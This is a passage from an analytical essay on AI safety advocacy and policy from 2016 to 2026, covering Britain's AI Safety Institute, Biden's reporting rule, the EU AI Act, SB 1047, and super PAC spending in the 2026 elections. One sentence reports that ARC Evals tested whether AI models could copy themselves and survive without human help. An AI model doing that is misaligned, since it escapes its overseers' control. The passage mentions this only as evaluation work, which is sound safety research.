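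Kingdon's account mostly supports the narrower criticism, that the community was unprepared. It gives little reason to think that a louder campaign in 2017 would have opened a policy window, but strong reason to have had a bill drafted by 2022. Kingdon also thought advocates had to spend years "softening up" officials and specialists, so that a proposal seemed familiar when a window opened. So besides drafting a bill, advocates would have needed to meet regularly with people who had no immediate use for the idea, which is tedious but not very expensive.

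The critics can also cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but people can't yet tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, so many businesses and users depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. People who quote only the part about early change being easy turn the dilemma into an argument for acting early, but the difficulty of knowing what to change is just as important. For example, a legislator who wanted to control AI in 2016 might well have written rules for robots.

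"Easy" here also refers only to changing a technology before anyone has built much with it. The critics' argument requires that persuading a legislature to require the change be easy too, and it may not be. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. That advice favors measures such as monitoring, or thresholds that an agency can revise, over a permanent ban or a detailed licensing code.

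### The blank page of 2023

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that advocacy was easiest after ChatGPT's release rather than before it. Safety advocates in 2023 were framing the issue on "a blank piece of paper", Leicht writes. They could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies, and neither side yet thought of AI safety as the other party's cause. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before he founded Britain's AI safety institute and held the Bletchley summit.

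By February 2025, when Leicht wrote this, politicians' aides could find an expert's position on SB 1047 with one search, and many Republicans associated safety with Biden. The change was already under way by April 2024, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who works on AI, called licensing advanced models "the wrong path" and said that doubts about it seemed to be spreading, according to a Politico article quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

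By 2023, ethics advocates had spent years telling officials what counted as risky AI, and the EU had a draft law built around their concerns. Leicht describes only the lack of a party line on catastrophic risk. American politicians had no party line on it in 2017 either, but few of them were asking anyone to explain AI then.

OpenSecrets reports that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 129 in the first quarter of 2023 to 235 in the second and 323 in the third. Wasil held most of his meetings with congressional staff in that second quarter. ChatGPT had made officials curious about AI and given industry a reason to lobby at almost the same time. Before 2023, advocates would have had less competition but also a less interested audience. The first half of 2023 probably came closest to offering an interested audience with little competition, but it was too short for anyone who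 still had to hire staff and write a bill.

### What a quiet period could have yielded

Perry and Uuk suggested that advocates start with measures that require little political capital and make later ones easier, such as an advisory body. This was realistic well before 2023. The National AI Initiative Act, which the Future of Life Institute had endorsed, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense act. It created an office to coordinate federal work on AI and ordered the voluntary framework for managing risk. Leicht calls such bipartisan dealmaking out of public view "Secret Congress", and thinks it works only for policies that cost little money and require little political capital.

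A small federal team for testing advanced models would probably have been cheap enough to fund. It would have had little to test in 2019, but it could have entered 2023 with experienced staff and a basis in statute. The institute that the United States set up that year had neither. Such a team looks like the most valuable thing that advocates had a decent chance of getting before industry lobbying grew.

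The answer is less clear for reporting rules. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The reporting threshold Biden later set was about 300 times higher, so a law using it would have applied to no one at first, and companies might not have bothered to fight it. But they might also have opposed it as a precedent, and legislators would have wondered why they should pass it. A statute would have been more durable than Biden's order, since Trump couldn't have revoked it on his first day back in office, as he did the order.

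Binding limits, such as licences or a cap on training, probably could not have passed. They would have cost identifiable companies money, and those companies already had lobbyists and legislators' trust, while the public had no victims to rally around. An unexpected win was possible, but it might have lasted no longer than Virginia's ban on police use of facial recognition.

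## What the quiet years produced

By 2023 the AI safety community had secured very few laws, but it had trained people, contacts in government and some half-developed ideas. Defenders of restraint think this groundwork proved useful once officials became interested in advanced AI. They can point to Britain's AI Safety Institute, the requirement in President Biden's executive order that developers report very large training runs, the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the eminent scientists who signed the extinction statement. Their argument is strongest where the groundwork came before ChatGPT, but quite a lot of it came afterwards.

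### Britain's AI Safety Institute

British officials had been hearing from the community since at least 2016. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks, joined the existing university institutes in 2020, according to TIME. It lists policy briefs and comments it has written for government departments. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* mentioned non-aligned AGI in 2021, though it isn't clear who persuaded officials to include it. To address it, the government promised to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI risks, which included checking how much technical expertise it had, and to work with researchers on preventing catastrophes.

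Little seems to have come of the first promise. In June 2023 the department in charge of AI had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced systems, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join in April. The strategy had also promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022, but it did not come out until March 2023. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) gives its subtitle as "A Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation".

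Then, in the spring of 2023, the government took only weeks to set up a task force modelled on its Covid vaccine unit. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the main AI companies, helped design it, according to a 2024 profile in TIME. The task force became a permanent institute in November, and the UK government paper announcing this compared ChatGPT's release to the launch of Sputnik. On this evidence, ChatGPT's release, a willing prime minister and a well-connected entrepreneur explain the decision better than years of patient advice do.

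The community's contribution is much easier to see in the staffing. The task force's first advisers included Paul Christiano, and it hired people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, two of the community's research groups. It also took on ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 11 weeks, the team's combined experience with frontier AI rose from three years to more than fifty. The progress report was partly a recruitment advertisement, so it presented this growth favorably, but the appointments it listed were real. Without these people, the government would have had to train its own testers or borrow them from the companies it wanted to test.

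Hostile observers reported the same influence. The British magazine *spiked* (2023) complained that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". In October 2023 a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that researchers focused on long-term risks largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Critics of a network have as much reason to exaggerate its power as its members do, and neither group's account distinguishes between filling existing jobs and creating new ones.

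### The American reporting rule

Influence is better documented in the United States. Jason Matheny once worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Washington center he founded in 2019 received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in its first three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and brought in a colleague from the center, Ben Buchanan, who became one of the main designers of limits on selling advanced chips to China. The first limits came out in October 2022. Experts working quietly had therefore helped produce a binding rule before ChatGPT existed, though officials wanted it mainly to hold back China.

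Matheny went on to run RAND, a large policy research organization, which helped write Biden's order in 2023. The details come from a hostile source, a letter to Matheny in which Senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of helping the government censor Americans (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). But the letter cites Matheny's own acknowledgment that RAND had assisted. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting rule.

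Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six policies that RAND's Jeff Alstott had recommended to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, and Biden signed the order on 30 October. Drafting must have been well advanced by the time Alstott testified, so he may have been recommending policies that were already in the draft.

Much of the work on the text was recent. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study AI risk in April 2023. That month, according to the Politico investigation, Alstott was circulating a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Wasil began his own meetings in May without a draft. The community was better prepared than his experience suggests, but its members weren't sharing what they had.

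The earlier years produced trust. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in Biden's White House, and officials writing an order in a hurry are likely to call former colleagues. It would have been hard to build that trust between ChatGPT's release and the following October.

The idea of using computation as the trigger had several sources. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and coauthors from across the field argue for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on the grounds that officials can count chips and deny people access to them, and that only a few companies make the best ones. The lead authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of the Oxford institute, and Cambridge. But the paper came out after the order, and AI companies had also supported thresholds, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

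Officials also had their own reasons to act. In 80,000 Hours' *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, Collins, who had worked on AI in the White House, said that worries about AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons fit easily into existing national security priorities. Many people in government had worried about both for years, independently of the AI safety community. They would probably have wanted to know who was training the largest models, although without RAND they might have chosen a less precise way of finding out.

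### The European rules on general-purpose models

In Europe, the groundwork clearly came before ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute had been asking for obligations on general-purpose systems for more than a year when OpenAI released it. EU governments agreed on their common position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after the release. Their text already covered general-purpose systems, and six days was too soon for it to have been drafted in response.

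It is harder to say how much of this the institute caused. Digital rights groups were asking for the same thing, and ChatGPT then made the gap in the draft obvious. The institute probably deserves some credit for getting the subject into the negotiations early, and less for the final rules.

Whatever credit the Brussels team deserves for the European rules belongs to advocacy. The team lobbied for a specific binding law, which most of the community avoided doing. Defenders of restraint can't reasonably count the rules as a product of restraint, and critics can fairly ask what ten such teams would have achieved.

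The final Act's threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth of the American one. Clark (2024) estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a training run would cost roughly $10 million at the lower threshold and $100 million at the higher one. Many companies, probably including France's Mistral, had spent $10 million on a single run, but very few had spent $100 million. Clark expected the EU to regulate far more companies than it had planned.

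The Act sensibly lets the European Commission change the threshold as the technology improves. In the United States, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the measure had emerged in "good faith" but was becoming obsolete by 2024, because developers were doing more with less computation. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute agreed that regulators should be nimble, but suspected that some critics of the threshold really wanted no regulation. Leicht's view in *A Moving Target* is closer to Jernite's. He complains that the European drafters kept writing rules for the latest kind of AI and finding it had changed, so a separate code of practice had to make further adjustments.

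### The scientists who signed

Hinton and Bengio earned their reputations in machine learning, independently of the AI safety community. The community could supply the argument, the wording and somebody to collect signatures.

It had supplied the argument by 2015, when both men signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, though the argument may not have persuaded them of much at the time. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, and that recent progress had changed his mind.

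The Center for AI Safety, which collected the signatures, was new. It received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote in a reply to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* that he had expected a flood of interest in AI and had moved much of his time from technical work to outreach during 2022. Part of his reason was that well-connected people at a party had seemed increasingly anxious about AI. He also held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. This is evidence that a few months of preparation by someone attentive could be enough, at least when famous scientists were already worried.

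The names on the statement mattered in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, surprised the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at a meeting in May 2023 by asking why they had signed the statement. TIME's chronology puts the meeting slightly before the statement was published, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's sources misremembered the order. In June, Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about extreme risks. When he announced the summit that month, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

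But Britain had created its task force before either the meeting or the statement. The signatories can take some credit for the summit and what followed, including the report on the science of AI risk that Britain asked Bengio to lead (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*).

### The collapse of FTX

Restraint was supposed to protect the community's reputation until the community needed it. In November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and he was later convicted of fraud. He had been the best-known follower of effective altruism, a movement for doing good by careful calculation that supplied much of the community's money and staff.

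People disagreed about how much harm this did. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the public connected Bankman-Fried with AI risk. Another agreed about the public but thought officials and journalists had made the connection, because details such as FTX's large stake in Anthropic kept coming up in the background. This commenter thought the scandal had "seriously undermined the insider credibility" of the community's most powerful members, though enough remained to work with.

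The hiring in Britain and the drafting in Washington both happened within a year of the collapse, which suggests the second commenter was right about what remained. The timing doesn't show what the community lost, because an official who decided not to return a call would leave no record. The scandal also didn't go away. In October 2023, Politico introduced effective altruism to its readers as a movement made famous by a disgraced founder. Three years after the collapse, Fortune (2025) was still reporting attacks on the community's funders, by then from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work and that leaders of all parties shared its view of the risks.

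A community that avoids rash predictions and premature bills can still lose credibility because of a donor's crime. An organization with thousands of small donors would have been less exposed, but people who avoid public campaigns attract few small donors.

Working quietly also created a reputation problem. Politico's article was damaging largely because readers hadn't known that a foundation was paying for staff in the offices of senators who were negotiating AI bills. Each of the three senators leading on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that "it's all kind of hidden". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

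Horizon's director replied that the program pursued no particular policy and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Other foundations pay for congressional fellows in the same way. The senators' offices insisted that they made their own decisions. Even if all of that is true, a registered lobbyist with a public list of demands would have been harder to expose, because everyone would already have known what the lobbyist wanted.

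### What was left by December 2026

According to Cruz's letter, RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn Biden's order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress passed nothing of the kind, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris, and a few days after that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also dropping the word "safety".

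Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wrote in Transformer in November 2025 that policymakers' interest had "waxed and waned dramatically". She thought changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition could all have contributed. The AI Now Institute, an AI industry critic outside the safety community that works mostly on present harms, also described a "total reversal" in Washington that had begun late in Biden's term. A member of Canada's task force on AI strategy counted four people out of thirty who were focused on safety, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026).

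Still, more survived than the speeches would suggest:

| Measure | Can it bind companies? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule in Biden's order | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Britain's institute | No | Operating under a new name |
| US institute | No | Renamed in June 2025 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Signed in September 2025 |
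| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Signed in December 2025, after the governor weakened it |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

SB 53, which followed the failed SB 1047, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in Biden's order, which is no longer in force. A federal law could still override both state laws, and in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht describes bargaining in 2026 over whether one should.

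The newest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and a group of companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

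Green-Lowe wanted outside audits, among other measures, but nobody has traced the accord to the community's early work, and companies can break its voluntary promises without breaking the law. Still, the accord fits Whittlestone's expectation that official interest would eventually return. She had advised advocates to use the lull to write blueprints for rules that weren't yet politically possible, and to back measures that governments wanted for other reasons, such as better preparation for cyberattacks.

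People who think the quiet approach worked can reasonably cite Britain. A year after ChatGPT's release, the government had a body testing advanced models. That body, now the AI Security Institute, had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public launch. It has outlasted the prime minister who founded it, and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says it is respected in both Washington and Brussels.

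The institute, however, has no power over companies. In 2023 the government asked companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and a company's most valuable secret, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request, privately admitted that making it had been a mistake, and decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such relationships are hard to avoid "if you're in a purely voluntary regime". An institute without power over companies may last partly because nobody has much reason to abolish it.

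Whether a policy lasted seems to have depended more on its legal form than on public support, since a statute is much harder to undo than an order. The opposing view is that quiet experts won things that were easy to reverse because no group of voters would defend them. The reporting rule fits this view, since one signature ended it with little public protest. The other cases fit it less well. Few voters anywhere care about the European duties on general-purpose models, yet those duties survived while the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk uses. Britain's institute never had a popular following either.

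Passing a statute may require popular support, though. The European rules passed as part of a large bill backed by a broad coalition, and the RAND researchers who wanted Congress to act had no such coalition. Voters can also protect a rule from a hostile government, as they may have done for state child safety laws in 2025. But they might not have saved the reporting rule, because Trump won the 2024 election on a Republican platform that promised to repeal Biden's order.

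## Whether the 2023 surge in advocacy provoked its opposition

By the end of 2025, safety advocates faced opponents who had allies in the White House and about $100 million to spend on elections. One explanation is counter-mobilization, in which a campaign provokes organized opposition. On this account, investors and AI companies organized because safety advocates had become so visible in 2023, and the opposition would otherwise have been weaker or come later.

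Evidence that opponents disliked the advocates isn't enough to show that the 2023 surge provoked them, because an industry that attacks its loudest critics might have fought regulation without them. Whether early restraint helped depends on what caused the opposition. If it was the advocates' visibility, a campaign in 2016 would have brought opponents out years sooner, so restraint delayed the opposition. But if opponents organize because they have a lot of money at stake, restraint only gave them time to get richer.

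### October 2023

Opposition appeared first in the press. On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of congressional staff whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench firms like OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. The foundation's spokesperson replied that the rules would burden those companies and spare smaller ones.

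Other outlets repeated the story with fewer qualifications. The next day The New American, a right-wing magazine, published *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* (Miguel, 2023), which alleged that rich companies were paying to spread fear of AI to get favorable policies. Three days later Fortune wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

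This coverage was a reaction to quiet influence rather than public campaigning, but open advocacy was growing too. A week after the Politico story, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded safety groups had appeared within months and that the Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. One of the new groups said it had already met two dozen lawmakers.

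In the same week, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this a form of murder. In an essay that June, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement, he had attacked people who warned of extinction, so the community's publicity clearly provoked him to write. But the manifesto also listed "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among its enemies, which suggests that he would have objected to regulation no matter who proposed it.

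Andreessen had allies in effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible and whose name mocks effective altruism. The movement began in 2022, before ChatGPT and the pause letter, so it can't have started as a response to the campaigning of 2023, although it became much better known that year.

### SB 1047

The first big legislative fight was over California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was among the bill's sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

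OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did academics who worried that the original developer of a model anyone can download and modify might be liable for what a stranger did with a copy. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the penalties, but Leicht observed in Tech Policy Press that academics and smaller companies mostly still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

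Leicht expected these opponents to be more effective next time, because they now knew one another and had practiced their arguments. That was only partly right, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year later and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act three months after that. Both laws are milder than SB 1047, so the opposition may have limited what advocates could get, but it didn't block them entirely.

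### Attempts to bar state laws

Opponents also tried to override the states through the federal government, an approach known as pre-emption:

- **May to July 2025:** The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.
- **November 2025:** Republicans were circulating similar language again, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The Washington news outlet NOTUS attributes both of that year's failures to opposition in both parties.
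- **December 2025:** Trump signed his executive order against some state laws.
- **June 2026:** Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had opposed licensing, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws for three years. Their draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
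- **November 2026:** The matter was still unsettled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt since the previous December.

Most of the state laws that Congress tried to block in 2025 dealt with things like faked images, hiring software and chatbots. Companies would have had a reason to oppose these laws even if nobody had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

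### Two political networks

In late August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. The network has one affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

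The super PAC network's purpose is disputed. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported that its backers wanted "to quash a philosophical debate" over the risk of AI overpowering humanity. That is the most direct evidence that safety advocates provoked their opponents. Longterm Wiki's *AI super PAC aligned with Techno-Optimist Manifesto* similarly traces the network's philosophy to Andreessen. But the network gives a broader purpose in its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation", help China gain the lead in AI or make AI's benefits harder to deliver, and anyone who supports such policies.

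A rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Brad Carson, one of Public First's leaders, had co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was part of the 2023 surge in advocacy. So in election spending, safety advocates were responding to their opponents' campaign.

Public First also works through affiliates for each party. Anthropic gave Public First's associated nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in early 2026 (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but the network could reasonably be more open, given that it asks AI companies for more openness.

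### The case against the rules

Leading the Future argues for a single national standard so that a company selling the same model everywhere doesn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. The argument is sensible, and many safety advocates would also prefer a good federal law. But it supports replacing state laws with a federal one, whereas the ban on state laws that the House passed in 2025 included no safety rules to replace them. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking the states.

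In his veto message, Newsom objected to SB 1047's design. He argued that a bill based on a model's size and cost would ignore whether anyone was using the model for something risky. He also argued that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters could answer that the largest models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before, but a threshold based on cost would still miss dangerous small models.

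Some people worried about AI also opposed licensing. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners", according to the Politico investigation. His company would probably have been one of the winners, so his objection is harder to dismiss than the usual complaint from a company facing regulation.

If AI speeds up the search for new medicines, a rule that slows AI might lead to preventable deaths, as Andreessen argues. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to do harm there. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. Andreessen's argument is much weaker against a law like SB 53, which requires plans and reports and would barely slow anyone down.

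Opponents still see room for compromise. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a presidential veto to steer legislators towards light rules that address people's main concerns. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation.

### Other explanations

The cryptocurrency industry is probably the best comparison. It built the same kind of political operation before the AI industry did, although no large movement was warning that its products might kill everyone. Its super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge sum and used it to punish candidates who favored strict regulation and support friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its main donors, and NOTUS reports that Leading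 the Future set out to repeat Fairshake's success.

An industry facing costly rules can oppose them without a safety movement provoking it, but it needs some reason to fear regulation. The crypto industry got that reason from regulators and a few hostile senators.

Growing profits also fit the timing of the opposition. Lobbying on AI jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the business look enormously valuable, but safety advocates became prominent the same year, so the two causes are hard to separate. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, told NOTUS that Leading the Future's $100 million was a venture capital investment, because the returns from favorable policy "could be trillions". Bores was the network's first target and has no reason to be generous about its motives, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. If even $1 billion was at stake, a 10% chance of protecting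 it would be worth the full $100 million.

Companies lobbied against the AI Act in Europe even though campaigns there have nothing like super PACs. The EU's 2026 postponement did not apply to the general-purpose AI duties that safety advocates had wanted, which is the reverse of what one would expect if those advocates had been the main cause of the opposition. France partly fits the claim that advocacy provoked opposition, since Leicht thought its government had made interfering with safety efforts a priority, but France also had a leading AI company of its own to protect.

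The change of administration explains some of what happened in 2025, because a federal ban on state AI laws became realistic once Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. But the dispute never strictly followed party lines. In Florida's race for governor, Leading the Future funded a committee supporting the Republican Byron Donalds. Public First also ran advertisements for him, praising his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

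The last alternative explanation is that specific bills provoked the opposition. In that case, safety advocates would bear some responsibility, because they helped write or promote the bills. Companies mobilized against SB 1047 because it would have bound them, and Leading the Future went after Bores because of his law. Nobody seems to have organized against the dozens of meetings that Akash Wasil held with congressional staff in 2023.

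The most plausible version of the causal claim is therefore fairly narrow. Binding proposals provoked opposition, but companies would have opposed anyone who threatened them with similar costs. Publicity affected the opponents' rhetoric and perhaps made a few rich investors care more than their financial interests required.

If that is right, people could have drafted bills, trained advocates and met officials in 2018 without provoking industry opposition. A serious attempt to pass a licensing law would have provoked it, though the companies would have had less AI revenue to defend. Restraint probably did postpone some opposition, but it also meant that opponents could raise $100 million when the conflict came.

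### The 2026 elections

The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this to support or oppose Bores, a House candidate in New York's 12th district. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money probably did not decide the race. It spent about $8 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) put total spending by pro-safety groups at $19 million. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and had no big AI spender behind him. On election night he told the two companies behind the networks, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

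The networks then became cautious. By 26 October they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, and Sledge found that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future ended with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped fund Leading the Future, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

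The main figures below come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The Colorado result comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the general-election totals come from The Intercept's analysis, as summarized in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
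| Largest known individual donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| New York's 12th district, primary | $8.1 million against Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores, who lost |
| All general-election races, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| South Carolina, Senate | Up to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), who lost | – |
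| Florida's 25th district | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (D), who won | $0.86 million for Scott Singer (R), who lost |
| Montana's 1st district | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (R), who lost | – |
| Colorado's 8th district | – | $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (R), who lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (R), who won |

The industry spent $4.8 million on the South Carolina race, more than on any other competitive general-election race. That figure includes money from Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers. White's total for the race is nearly $4.1 million. The winner, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline".

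Party seems to explain the results in the table better than positions on AI do. Leading the Future's losing candidates in South Carolina and Montana were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, and Public First's Republican in Florida also lost. Public First interpreted the results as a victory for safety advocates, but the two networks opposed each other directly in New York and in Florida's 25th district, and Leading the Future got the result it wanted both times despite spending less.

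Other rich donors also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races. Crypto's super PACs spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. An industry can lose an expensive race even if voters have no view of its product.

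### Whether the spending backfired

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the industry's money had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Bores said much the same after losing. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said that knowing an AI super PAC had helped a candidate would make them less likely to support that candidate. The true effect is probably smaller, because the poll was commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher regulation, and because people often tell pollsters they dislike campaign money.

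Voters can't have learned much about AI from the advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that Leading the Future's Republican affiliate ran for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence. Any increase in AI's salience came mainly from news coverage of who was paying for the advertisements, and from opponents who attacked the candidates for having that money spent on their behalf.

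The failed attempt to bar state AI laws may have hurt its supporters more than the super PAC money did. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democratic groups ran advertisements attacking House Republicans for their 2025 vote, and that Democrats unseated Republicans in targeted districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. The Republicans might have lost anyway in such a bad year for their party, but the vote gave Democrats an issue to campaign on.

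### What voters were angry about

The clearest AI-related votes were about data centers. Voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

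Estimates of how much this mattered to the national result depend on what pollsters asked. In one post-election poll, 1% of voters chose AI as the issue that had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option. An NBC poll in October found that 3% considered data centers the country's most important issue. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which over half of voters said data centers were a major factor. These findings are compatible because an issue can matter to most voters even if few rank it first.

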